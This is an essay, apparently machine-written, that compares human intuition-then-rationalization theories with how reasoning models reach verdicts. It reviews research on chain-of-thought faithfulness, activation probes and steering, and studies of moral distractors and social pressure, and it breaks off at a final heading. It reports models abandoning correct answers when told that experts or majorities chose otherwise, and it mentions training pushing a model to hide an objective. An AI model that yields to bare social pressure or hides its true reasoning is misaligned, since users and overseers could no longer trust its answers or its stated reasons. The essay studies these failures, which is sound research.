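# Intuition-then-justification theories of human moral reasoning as models of how AI reasoning models deliberate

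## The question and the four human theories behind it

Several theories in moral psychology hold that people reach moral verdicts quickly, by intuition, and look for reasons afterwards. On this view, much of what passes for moral reasoning is rationalization, in which people present those reasons as if they had led to the verdict. Reasoning models, the language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, also give reasons with their verdicts, which raises a similar question about whether the reasons led to the verdicts.

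Suppose someone asks a reasoning model how to read the messages on a partner's phone without the partner finding out, and adds that they fear for their safety. The model writes several paragraphs about whether to help. The person may be a victim of abuse who needs evidence, so help could matter a great deal, but the same instructions would help a stalker, and the request gives no way to tell the two apart. The model then refuses and suggests a helpline. The reasoning may have produced the refusal, or the words "without the partner finding out" may have settled the answer before the reasoning began, so that the paragraphs only justified it afterward. Reading the paragraphs more closely won't help much in deciding which happened, because both processes could produce the same text.

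Many researchers nonetheless treat such text as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on written model reasoning. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the underlying computation. This estimate is rough. When humans checked 100 of the papers, their ratings were within one step of the automatic ones on a five-level scale 80% of the time. For moral questions, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the worry that a model's justifications can be fluent without any causal connection to its outputs. If so, grading the justifications may reveal little about the judgment.

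### How a language model writes, and what a chain of thought is

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes all the text so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so everything the model has written becomes part of the input for the next token.

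The model turns the input into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers these layers compute for a particular text are the model's activations. (The weights are separate numbers that are fixed in training and stay the same across requests.) Activations can hold information that never appears in the text, and the computation for a new token can draw on the activations at earlier tokens. So a model could in principle have something like "refuse" in its activations by the end of the user's message, and that information would still be available while it wrote even-handed paragraphs about both sides.

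A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, computes 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to reach 30 cm. This breaks the problem into smaller ones, and once the model has written "13 cm", it only has to add. A reader can also check that the steps lead to 30. The refusal can't be checked this way, because the same worries about stalkers and victims could have ended in "comply".

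An ordinary chat model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then to give answers that human raters prefer. It writes a chain of thought if a user asks it to think step by step. A reasoning model gets further training, usually reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and writes long chains of thought without being asked.

### The four theories

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt set out social intuitionism in 2001 as a model with six links. It holds that moral verdicts normally come from fast intuitions and that people construct reasons afterwards, mostly to justify those verdicts to others. Reasons still affect judgments in this model, but chiefly between people, when one person's argument changes another's intuitions.

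Moral dumbfounding is more a finding than a theory. People sometimes keep a moral verdict while admitting they have no reason for it. Haidt and his colleagues described participants who condemned harmless private acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog, and kept condemning them after dropping every reason they could think of.

People confabulate when they sincerely give a false account of why they acted as they did. Research on confabulation owes much to a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which showed that people often give plausible but wrong explanations for their choices. The effect is starker in split-brain patients, who have had the connection between the two halves of their brain cut. The half that controls speech confidently explains actions that the other half started.

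According to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarizes it, reasoning is for justifying oneself, convincing others, and evaluating their arguments. The theory predicts myside bias, the tendency to find and favour arguments for what one already believes, and predicts that people reason better in discussion with others than alone.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

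Discussions of these theories easily run together four claims. Applied to the request about the phone, they come to this:

- The order claim: the verdict forms before the reasons. The activations would already favour refusal when the user's message ends.
- The dependence claim: the verdict would have been the same without the reasons. Make the model answer at once, with no paragraphs, and it still refuses.
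- The accuracy claim: the stated reasons are not what caused the verdict. The paragraphs discuss stalkers, while some surface feature of the wording did the work. (Despite its name, this claim asserts that the reasons are inaccurate.)
- The function claim: reasoning serves to justify and persuade more than to find the answer. The model writes the paragraphs because they make a refusal acceptable to whoever reads it.

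The theories differ in which of these they assert.

| | Order | Dependence | Accuracy | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social intuitionism | Yes, as the normal case | Usually, for a person's own private reasons; not for reasons heard from others | Yes, as the normal case | Yes |
| Moral dumbfounding | Suggested | Yes, in the cases observed | Suggested | No position |
| Confabulation research | No position | No position | Yes, often | No position |
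| Argumentative theory | Often, when people argue for their own view | Often in solitude, less so in discussion | Not its main concern | Yes |

The order claim can hold while the dependence claim fails. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the ball's price is 10 cents. Writing out the steps changes that answer to 5 cents, because the ball's price plus the same price plus $1.00 must make $1.10. The same could happen with the request about the phone if the model first leaned towards helping a frightened person, then reversed itself after writing down who else might send that message.

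Suppose instead that the model would refuse with or without the paragraphs, and that they correctly give the risk of stalking as its reason for refusing. The dependence claim then holds, because the refusal doesn't depend on the paragraphs, but the accuracy claim fails, because the reason they give is true. It is also possible for the accuracy claim to hold while the dependence claim fails. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning steps performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. In such cases the answer can depend on the model having written something, even though the text doesn't explain the answer. The function of stated reasons doesn't determine their accuracy either, since a judge may write an opinion purely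 to persuade a higher court and still give her actual grounds for the decision.

Work on language models often blurs these distinctions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) defines post-hoc reasoning by its timing, as reasoning written after the model has determined a "pre-committed answer". But a common test for it is whether the model gives the same answer with and without the chain of thought, which measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Some researchers then treat the result as a measure of whether the stated reasons are true. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports evidence against inferring that a model's stated reasons are false because its answer stayed the same. Unchanged answers occurred mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was strong, whereas unfaithful reasoning, which does not reflect how the model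 reached its answer, was more likely where that belief was weak.

Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their conditions for a faithful chain of thought include causal dependence, meaning that the conclusion depends on the reasoning, and completeness, meaning that the reasoning includes every critical cause. The dependence claim is that the first condition fails. The accuracy claim is stronger than the claim that completeness fails, since a text can omit one cause and describe another correctly.

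### Who has drawn the comparison

*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) is an early use of Haidt's contrast between judgment and reasoning in the study of language models. It also refers in passing to the alignment of popular models as their "moral intuition", with the qualifier "if we may say". *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) goes further and applies the argumentative theory to debates between language models.

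Barez and colleagues make the most explicit comparison, in an appendix on whether chains of thought mirror human reasoning. They do not claim that language models think like humans, and they describe the human phenomena only as "conceptually similar". These include the mistaken explanations that Nisbett and Wilson documented and the split-brain patients, a parallel they call speculative. The cases share a mismatch between parallel processing and a sequential account of it. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the fact, recognize the multiplication table and compute the division at the same time, while its chain of thought describes only one procedure. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models, and it bears mainly on the accuracy claim. An explanation can omit some causes without coming after the verdict, and they allow that on hard tasks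 the written steps may be a necessary part of the computation.

They also reject using the parallel to argue that nobody should ask more of a model than of a person. They answer that outside evidence such as official documents can test what people say in critical settings, while users often accept a chain of thought unchecked. Researchers may also inspect a model's activations, whereas inspecting a person's thoughts would raise legal and moral objections. Finally, they argue that training can push a model to hide an objective, while people do not normally undergo training that separates their real thoughts from their words. This last reason seems the weakest, because ordinary upbringing may do something similar if people learn through approval and disapproval which justifications others will accept.

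Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They recorded which neurons, the individual units inside the network, were prominent while a small chat model processed 54 moral prompts. They cite Haidt's account of rapid intuitions followed by slower rationalization, and note that training shapes language models to produce text that mimics human moral rationalization, but they "do not claim a structural analogy between human moral cognition and LLM activations". Their data would provide little support for such an analogy. About 5% of the neurons they analysed had ethics-related descriptions, but they did not change any activations, so they cannot say which neurons caused a verdict. The model was also not a reasoning model.

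Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reverse the comparison in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* and model people as though they had a language model in their brains. They describe a decision as a sequence *x*, *y*, *z*, where *y* is the act or verdict, *x* is what came before it and *z* is what the person says later. Each item is generated from what precedes it, so *x* causes *y* by construction. In rationalist theories of moral judgment, such as Lawrence Kohlberg's, *x* is also assumed to justify *y*. In intuitionist theories, the justification is in *z*, and *x* may or may not justify anything.

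Intuitionist theories are about explanations given after a verdict. A chat model that refuses first and explains itself when the user objects has written this kind of text, a *z*. A reasoning model's chain of thought belongs to *x*, because the model writes it before the verdict and then reads it as input. This makes the whole comparison harder, since evidence that people's later explanations are false does not directly apply to the chain of thought. The chain of thought is rationalization only if an even earlier verdict guides it.

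The 2026 paper by Leibo and colleagues illustrates how that could happen. They treat intuition as a short chain of thought and deliberation as a long one from the same network, and the longer chain is not necessarily better. In their example, a supporter of gun control reads a table on crime in cities with and without a gun ban. At first glance, the ban seems to have worked. The supporter then calculates the ratios, which show the opposite. Deciding that the calculation must be flawed, the supporter finds a respectable-sounding objection to it and returns to the first answer. Leibo and colleagues wrote this example themselves, modelling it on experiments with human participants, so it illustrates what is possible under the theory and is not a record of how any person or model reasoned.

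Their theory also cannot show that people and language models deliberate alike, because it assumes they do. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2024 paper. Following the philosopher Richard Rorty, they ask readers to judge the model by its usefulness and do not present it as a description of how humans "really are".

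## Haidt's social intuitionist model, link by link

Social intuitionism is the only one of the four theories that takes a position on all four claims. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, offered it as an alternative to rationalist theories, in which a person weighs harm, rights and fairness like a judge before reaching a verdict. He called it plausible rather than established because much of his evidence came from research on nonmoral judgments. The theory is purely descriptive, and Haidt thinks that following moral intuitions can do great damage in areas such as public health.

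### Intuition, reasoning and the six links

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of liking or disliking, and without any awareness of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning is a conscious activity in which a person works through information about people to reach a moral judgment, and is aware of at least some of the steps. The two differ in whether the person is aware of the process behind the judgment, not in whether they are thinking or feeling, since both count as cognition.

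The model has six numbered links. Suppose a woman hears that a colleague secretly reads his wife's messages. She immediately feels that this is wrong, which is the intuitive judgment link (1). When someone asks her why, she looks for arguments to support that verdict, which is the post hoc reasoning link (2). She tells a friend those arguments, and they may change the friend's mind through the reasoned persuasion link (3). Haidt thinks such arguments work by triggering new intuitions in the listener, and that they seldom work when both people start with strong, opposing intuitions. Her friends' disapproval can also shift her own judgment without any arguments, through the social persuasion link (4).

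The last two links occur within one person. In the reasoned judgment link (5), the woman reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her first reaction. Haidt expects this mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. If the intuition is strong, she may state the reasoned verdict while her first reaction persists underneath, which psychologists call a dual attitude. In the private reflection link (6), thinking about the case sets off a second intuition that competes with the first. She might imagine the colleague's fear that his wife is in danger and feel some sympathy. She then goes with the stronger intuition or uses a rule to choose between them.

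Links 1 to 4 form the core of the model. Haidt holds that links 5 and 6 occur less often, and he suspects that reasoning one's way to an unwelcome conclusion may be common only among philosophers. Still, four of the six links involve reasoning, and he gives three of them (3, 5 and 6) a real effect on moral judgment. His version of the dependence claim therefore covers only a person's own private reasons.

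### Four reasons to doubt that reasoning is the cause

Haidt begins by pointing out how much of social life depends on automatic evaluation. People who see five seconds of a stranger's behaviour form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. If other judgments of people arise this quickly, moral ones probably can too.

Haidt then argues that people reason like lawyers when they have something to defend. He cites a 1979 experiment in which students with strong views on the death penalty read research on both sides, accepted the findings that supported their views and criticized the rest. He accepts that reasoning can be objective when a person has time, wants to be accurate and has no prior verdict or friendship at stake. He thinks these conditions may hold for hypothetical dilemmas in a laboratory, but not for gossip or arguments.

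His third reason is that people lack access to the causes of their judgments, so they justify them with reasons their culture accepts. Young children often say that an act is wrong because the person will get punished. But they can't be judging by that rule, because children of the same age also say that hitting is wrong when nobody punishes it, and even when an adult orders it.

The fourth reason is that moral action seems to follow moral emotion more closely than moral reasoning. Psychopaths know the rules and understand the harm they do, but don't care. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex reason normally, even about hypothetical moral dilemmas, but make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

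These reasons support different claims. The first two show that intuition could produce moral judgments and that reasoning can be biased, but mostly with evidence from outside morality. The fourth is about behaviour, and it may even count against the theory's account of judgment, because the patients feel very little and still solve hypothetical dilemmas normally. The example of the children bears on the accuracy claim but doesn't establish the dependence claim, because a false reason doesn't show that the child would have reached the same verdict without thinking. To test the dependence claim, Haidt proposed interfering with people's reasoning while they judge, though he had not yet run the experiment. If he is right, their arguments should get worse and their verdicts should stay the same.

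### Objections and replies

David Pizarro and Paul Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, objected that a fast intuition may itself be the product of earlier reasoning. A person who gives up meat on principle may later feel disgust at the sight of it, and someone who looks only at that moment would miss the argument that produced the feeling. They added that people can change their reactions by deliberately thinking about a situation differently, or by choosing which situations to enter. Haidt replied in the same year, in *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks*. He accepted that such things happen and said that his model already had room for them, but held that they are uncommon in everyday judgment. This turned the disagreement into one about frequency, which experiments on single judgments can't easily settle. (The psychologist Fiery Cushman has since argued that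 even rationalization can be useful, because reasons that people make up afterwards can guide later choices.)

Cordelia Fine (2006), in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, argued that reasoning can also interrupt an intuition as it occurs. She drew on research into prejudice showing that people who reject a stereotype can notice their automatic reaction and hold it back. With practice, this correction can also become automatic. Haidt's 2001 article partly answers this with the idea of a dual attitude, in which the old reaction may survive under the corrected verdict. But if the person states and acts on the corrected verdict, the verdict that matters to everyone else did depend on reasoning.

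The evidence on disgust raised a different problem. Haidt needed an experiment that changed an intuition directly, and he and Thalia Wheatley had run one. They hypnotized highly suggestible people to feel a pang of disgust at either the word "take" or the word "often", then had them judge six short stories containing one word or the other. The participants condemned the behaviour more strongly when the story contained the word that disgusted them. Many other researchers then tried to induce disgust with bad smells, dirty rooms and unpleasant films.

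In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, and it disappeared (−0.01) once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues replied that the effect depends on the person and the method, and that Landy and Goodwin had found a larger effect for tastes and smells. A 2020 replication across several laboratories weakens the point about taste, since people who were given a bitter drink before they judged showed no clear effect. These results don't refute the theory, because intuitions need not involve disgust, but they remove much of its direct causal evidence for link 1.

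More recent experiments by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues come closer to testing dependence. They present several versions of each dilemma, varying whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. The researchers can then estimate separately how much a person responds to norms, how much to consequences, and how much the person simply prefers to do nothing. Asking people to think about the reasons for their choices made them more sensitive to moral norms. If private reasoning only justified a verdict already reached, asking for reasons shouldn't have changed the choices. A defender of Haidt can answer that dilemmas set one intuition against another, and that his model allows private reflection to matter in such cases. The result limits the dependence claim but doesn't refute it for easy cases, where only one intuition is present.

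### Where the links fall in a reasoning model

In a table contrasting intuition and reasoning, Haidt describes reasoning as "platform independent", meaning that any rule-following organism or machine could run it, and ties intuition to the particular brain and body that houses it. Language models don't fit this division well. The table lists parallel processing and pattern matching under intuition, and both describe how a model computes each token. It lists step-by-step processing, which resembles a model's chain of thought, under reasoning. A language model therefore has much of what Haidt assigned to intuition, though it has no body and nobody has shown that it has feelings.

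The table below gives the nearest counterpart of each link in a reasoning model.

| Link | In a person | Nearest counterpart in a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive judgment | Common | An evaluation already present in the activations when the user's message ends |
| 2. Post hoc reasoning | Common | An explanation written after the answer, or a chain of thought that leads to an answer already settled |
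| 3. Reasoned persuasion | Common in the social setting, though it often fails | Arguments from the user or from another model in the conversation |
| 4. Social persuasion | Common | A bare opinion in the prompt; during training, the approval of raters |
| 5. Reasoned judgment | Rare | A chain of thought that applies a rule and overturns an initial leaning |
| 6. Private reflection | Rare | A chain of thought that describes someone's situation, after which the new text changes what the model computes |

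Like Haidt's links 5 and 6, a chain of thought comes before the verdict and involves no other person. Haidt calls these links rare because people seldom question their own attitudes, since doing so takes effort and they usually see no need. That reason doesn't apply to a reasoning model, which writes at length because it was trained to. But the text alone doesn't show that either link occurred. In the request about a partner's phone, a sentence about stalkers would be close to private reflection if writing it turned the model from helping to refusing. If the model was going to refuse anyway, the sentence belongs to link 2.

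The social links in Haidt's model have weaker counterparts in AI reasoning models. Haidt describes moral judgment as a process that involves many people over time, as friends argue, take sides and gradually adjust to one another. A model that answers a single request alone has nobody to argue with. Its social influences are the conversation so far, including anything the user has said in favour of one answer, and its training, in which human ratings may have rewarded some verdicts and styles of justification. People also carry the influence of one conversation into the next, but a model does so only if someone stores the text or trains the model on it.

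Haidt lists three signs of post hoc reasoning, and two are easy to look for in a model. The reasoner may change the facts of the story or bring in side issues, or may keep the same verdict when the facts change a great deal. To test for the second sign in the phone example, a researcher could add that the partner has agreed to the search, or that the phone belongs to the user's young child, and see whether the model still refuses but gives different reasons. The third sign, a long delay between the verdict and the first real reason, has no simple equivalent because the model writes its chain of thought before its verdict. Researchers have to look for an earlier verdict in the activations instead, and they can sometimes use these to predict a model's answer before it has written any reasoning.

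### What could play the part of an intuition

Haidt's definition of intuition requires consciousness, which nobody knows how to establish in a model, so a model may have no intuitions in his sense. A looser definition, based on what intuitions do, would count something in the activations as an intuition if it appeared early and favoured one verdict over another, and if changing it changed the verdict.

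The activations do contain moral information. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They worked with five categories from moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category they collected about 200 short scenarios and recorded the activations at the last token of each. Subtracting the average for the other scenarios from the average for, say, the care scenarios gave them a direction in the model's activation space:

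*v* = (mean activation for care) − (mean activation for the others)

They then measured how far the activations for new texts, Reddit posts that people had labelled by category, pointed along this direction.

In all seven models that had only learned to predict text, posts about each of the five categories scored higher on that category's direction. The separation was sometimes slight. Yu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.55 in every case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using whichever layer separated the posts best. Further training to follow instructions made some categories easier to separate and others harder. For example, care became easier to separate in one Llama model, while all five categories became harder in a Qwen model of similar size.

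Yu and colleagues also tested the directions by steering. They added a multiple of a direction to the model's activations and had the model fill in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers moved in the expected way, roughly in proportion to the amount added. This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's output.

The study is weaker evidence for anything like an intuition. The scenarios describe violations, so a direction that distinguishes care from loyalty identifies the kind of wrong but not necessarily whether an act is wrong. The questionnaire asks about general values, and the researchers took the ratings from the model's output probabilities, so the model did not deliberate about a case. The study partly meets the last of the three conditions, but leaves open whether these activations favour a verdict before the model begins to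 reason.

### Unpleasant stories and moral choices

Another approach copies the human experiments to test whether irrelevant feelings, or descriptions of them, change a model's verdicts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short stories before moral questions. One of the unpleasant stories was about a drunk man at a railway station who smells of urine and grabs the reader's sleeve. Others were pleasant or neutral, such as a quiet breakfast with the newspaper or an evening spent brushing out a complicated hairdo. The prompt then continued with "Later," and gave a choice between two actions, such as helping a hit-and-run victim or ignoring them.

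The main measure was the probability that the model gave to the action that follows a moral rule, as a share of the probability of the two actions together. In the questions with a clearly better action, the averages came out like this:

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
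| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The shifts of "over 30%" that Shaw and colleagues report come from Llama alone. In these averages, its probability of the better action fell by just under 30 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value. Most of the fall had nothing to do with emotion, since neutral stories lowered the probability by about 20 points on average and unpleasant stories lowered it by only another 9. Qwen's result is cleaner, because neutral stories did not lower its probability, while unpleasant ones lowered it by almost 13 points relative to neutral ones. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four models, shifted by about one point.

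The effect on judgments of other people was less consistent. When Shaw and colleagues asked whether everyday actions were wrong, an unpleasant story raised Qwen's average probability of "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%, while a neutral story raised it only to 17%. When they gave the same model long posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, it became more lenient, which a general shift toward harsher judgment would not explain. Its probability of blaming the writer fell from 49% to 12% after unpleasant stories, and neutral stories alone lowered it to 22%.

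In the Reddit test, the models gave a verdict first and an explanation second, the order Haidt describes. The verdicts often changed, but the moral themes of the explanations hardly did, according to an automatic classifier that scored them for the five moral foundations. This fits the idea that explanations come from a stock of acceptable reasons, regardless of what caused the verdict. But the classifier is crude and could miss a change in the argument that kept the same theme.

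The resemblance to people is doubtful for two reasons. First, the human effect the experiment is based on is small or absent, at least for disgust, so the weaker models are more easily swayed than people seem to be. Second, the story and the dilemma form one narrative about "you", and the question is what you would do, so a model may be predicting how a character behaves after a bad day. Shaw and colleagues found a sign of this in Qwen's written reasoning, which included a question about how the earlier experience might influence the person's decision. They suggest that stories in the training data often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour.

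In the one comparison available, reasoning made Qwen's choices more stable. On 50 of the clear-cut questions, unpleasant stories lowered its average from 95.5% to 88.0% when it answered at once, but only from 99.4% to 98.2% when it reasoned first. Some answers improved with reasoning, which is evidence against the dependence claim for this model, though the sample is small and covers only one small model.

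### Experts, majorities and the 82%

Social pressure had the opposite relation to reasoning. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models on two-choice factual and moral questions. Before each question they placed a note saying that experts, or most respondents, had chosen a particular option. Sometimes this was the answer the test counted as correct, and sometimes it was the other one. The note gave no argument, so it closely matches the social persuasion link.

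Kim and Flanigan calculated a harmful rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandoned when the note pointed to the wrong answer, and a beneficial rate, the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected when the note pointed to the right one. On factual questions the harmful rate averaged 32% and the beneficial rate 40%, so the models followed good advice more readily than bad. On moral questions both averaged 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to moral pressure regardless of its direction.

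Part of this has a simpler explanation. Before any note appeared, the models agreed with the test's moral labels 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would give, and GPT-4o agreed 48.6% of the time. A model whose own answers are unrelated to the labels has no way to treat notes that agree with the labels differently from notes that don't. Confusion over hard questions does not account for the low agreement, because by the paper's counts at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer on about two thirds of the moral items, and those answers still matched the label only about half the time. Either the models shared some habit, such as preferring one position on the page, or the labels did not suit the questions in their two-choice form. This makes the finding about direction much less secure, but it does not undermine the finding that bare endorsement changes many answers.

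Kim and Flanigan then asked the models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, and told them to ignore "irrelevant social noise". The harmful rate on moral questions rose from 37% to 51%, and the beneficial rate rose just as much. The harmful rate rose in six of the nine models in their table (they report seven in the text). A large part of the average increase came from the smallest model, which went from 12% to 91%. Without it, the average rose from about 40% to 46%. But GPT-4o also went from 13% to 34%. In a smaller test with notes from moral authorities, GPT-4o gave way 10% of the time with no reasoning, 32% with short reasoning, and 56% with no limit on the length of its reasoning.

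To examine the reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini sort 500 of these short texts, half of them on moral questions, into four types. In 81.6% of the moral texts, the note had influenced the argument itself. For example, after a note about what most people had answered, one model reasoned that staying up late to help your boss is "commonly accepted" and therefore morally fine. In another 16%, the reasoning reached the original answer, but the model then gave the other one. This second type was about twice as common on factual questions, at 35%.

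The 81.6% is a share of 250 texts, all from cases where a misleading note had already made the model abandon its answer, so it does not measure how often notes affect reasoning in general. Kim and Flanigan did not classify texts from cases where the model kept its answer, and an argument for the answer named in the note would tend to look contaminated by the note whatever its source. They describe the pattern as rationalization, but showing this would require evidence that the note had settled the answer before the writing began. Several models abandoned their answers more often when they reasoned, which suggests otherwise. GPT-4o often kept its answer when it replied at once and gave it up when it reasoned, so the written reasoning seems to have helped cause those changes.

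The two experiments may have had different results because only one used irrelevant material that could seem to support an answer. A smelly stranger at a station gives no reason to ignore a hit-and-run victim, so a model that writes out the problem has a chance to disregard the stranger. "Leading experts say B" at least looks like evidence about the answer, so an uncertain model can use it to argue for B. Haidt expected other people's opinions to influence judgment mostly without reasoning, but in these models, reasoning often increased the influence of those opinions.

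## Whether the verdict is fixed before the reasoning is written

Kim and Flanigan's experiment left open whether a misleading note had settled the answer before the model began to write. According to the order claim, the answer is usually settled by then. Psychologists can only infer an early verdict in people, but researchers can look for one more directly in a reasoning model. They can record its activations when the user's message ends, change them, and run the model again from any point in its reasoning.

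### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something about a model from its activations. To look for an early refusal in cases like the phone request, they would collect a few thousand requests, let the model reason about each one and answer it, and label each answer 1 for a refusal or 0 for compliance. They would also save the activations at one fixed position, such as the last token before the reasoning starts. This gives a long list of numbers, *h*, for each request, which the probe turns into a probability of refusal:

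*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The list *w* contains one weight for each activation in *h*, and *w* · *h* is the sum of each activation times its weight. Adding the constant *b* gives a total, which the sigmoid function converts into *p*, a number between 0 and 1. For example, with two activations *h* = (0.5, 2), weights *w* = (1, 0.8) and *b* = −1, the total is 0.5 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.1. This gives *p* ≈ 0.75, so the probe predicts a refusal.

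Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* rises for the requests the model refused and falls for the others. The researchers then score the probe on requests held out of training. They mostly report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher *p* than a randomly chosen answered one. As before, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A high score means that the activations at that position contain something that predicts the answer, but researchers can't tell from the score what that is. If half the requests were about explosives and half about cakes, and the model refused only the first half, a probe that picked up the topic would score perfectly whether or not the model had decided yet. One control is to train a second classifier on the words of the prompt alone and see whether the probe does better. Another is to compare prompts that match in topic and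 difficulty but lead to different answers. Neither control is conclusive, because activations can contain a much richer description of the prompt than counts of its words do.

Steering, which Yu and colleagues used on moral categories, adds a causal test. Researchers shift the model's activations along the direction that separates the two outcomes, and compare this with an equally large shift in an unrelated direction. If only the first shift changes the answer, then the first direction influences the answer. When that influence occurs depends on when the researchers apply the shift.

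### Decisions that probes can predict in advance

Some decisions are highly predictable before a reasoning model has written anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to call a tool, which means sending a request to outside software such as a weather service. They trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of test questions. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes had an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

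Refusals are similarly predictable. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four reasoning models thousands of harmful requests and thousands of harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. With harmful and harmless requests pooled, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.97, but some of that accuracy may come from the probe telling the two kinds of request apart.

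Of this research, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* comes closest to testing moral verdicts. It asked five ordinary chat models whether actions such as "telling on people" are socially appropriate. Probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.993 for every model, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. Written reasoning also helped most on the puzzles, where it raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. On the social questions, it changed no model's accuracy by more than three points. Answers seem to be predictable before the reasoning mainly when the model can produce them without working anything out, as it can for simple questions about everyday conduct.

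### Reading the prompt instead of the verdict

On the tool-calling questions, the probe's accuracy may partly reflect cues in the prompt rather than a decision the model has already made. Some prompts in one set list no tools, and the other set combines simple tasks that the available tools can do with requests they don't fit. A probe could score well by detecting whether a suitable tool was available. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results include no classifier trained on the prompt's text, so they don't show how well such cues would predict the model's choice.

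Ri and colleagues included a text control, but it used only the first word that the model generated. That word predicted refusal poorly or not at all (0.50 to 0.60), so the probe wasn't just reading an opening like "I can't". The control doesn't cover the words of the request. The researchers also trained probes at 20 positions across the user's message. The signal was weak for most of the message and rose sharply at the end, so one alarming word probably doesn't explain the result. But the model has processed the whole request only at the end of the message, so a signal that merely summarized the request well would peak there too.

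*Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, found no evidence of an early decision in a model that chooses actions and may abstain. A classifier that saw only text predicted the model's decisions with an AUC of 0.631. Probes placed 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, which was statistically no better. At the end of the reasoning, the score rose to 0.976. Without the text baseline, 0.68 might have been mistaken for a weak early decision. This doesn't refute the results on refusal, which come from other models and a task with far higher early scores, but it shows that early decisions are not universal.

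Moral wording can also mislead researchers about what they have found inside a model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) looked for the components behind moral verdicts in 14 models. The features it located responded mostly to a moral word at the end of the prompt, such as "morally", and much less to what the prompt described. The models used the same internal pathway for every good-or-bad judgment tested, moral or not. A probe that seems to predict "wrong" might therefore depend on the question's phrasing or on a general negative evaluation.

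A general negative evaluation may still matter here. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* converted its probe directions into the words they made more likely. In some models, the words for the social questions included "unacceptable", "inappropriate" and "prohibited", along with a lot of gibberish. The paper concludes that the probe picks up a general concept from which the answer follows, and that the model probably doesn't store anything like "my answer is B". If a model represents an act as prohibited before it starts to write, that representation is close to an intuition in the looser sense, which defines an intuition by what it does. It remains uncertain whether the reasoning could still overturn it.

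### Readable early and committed early

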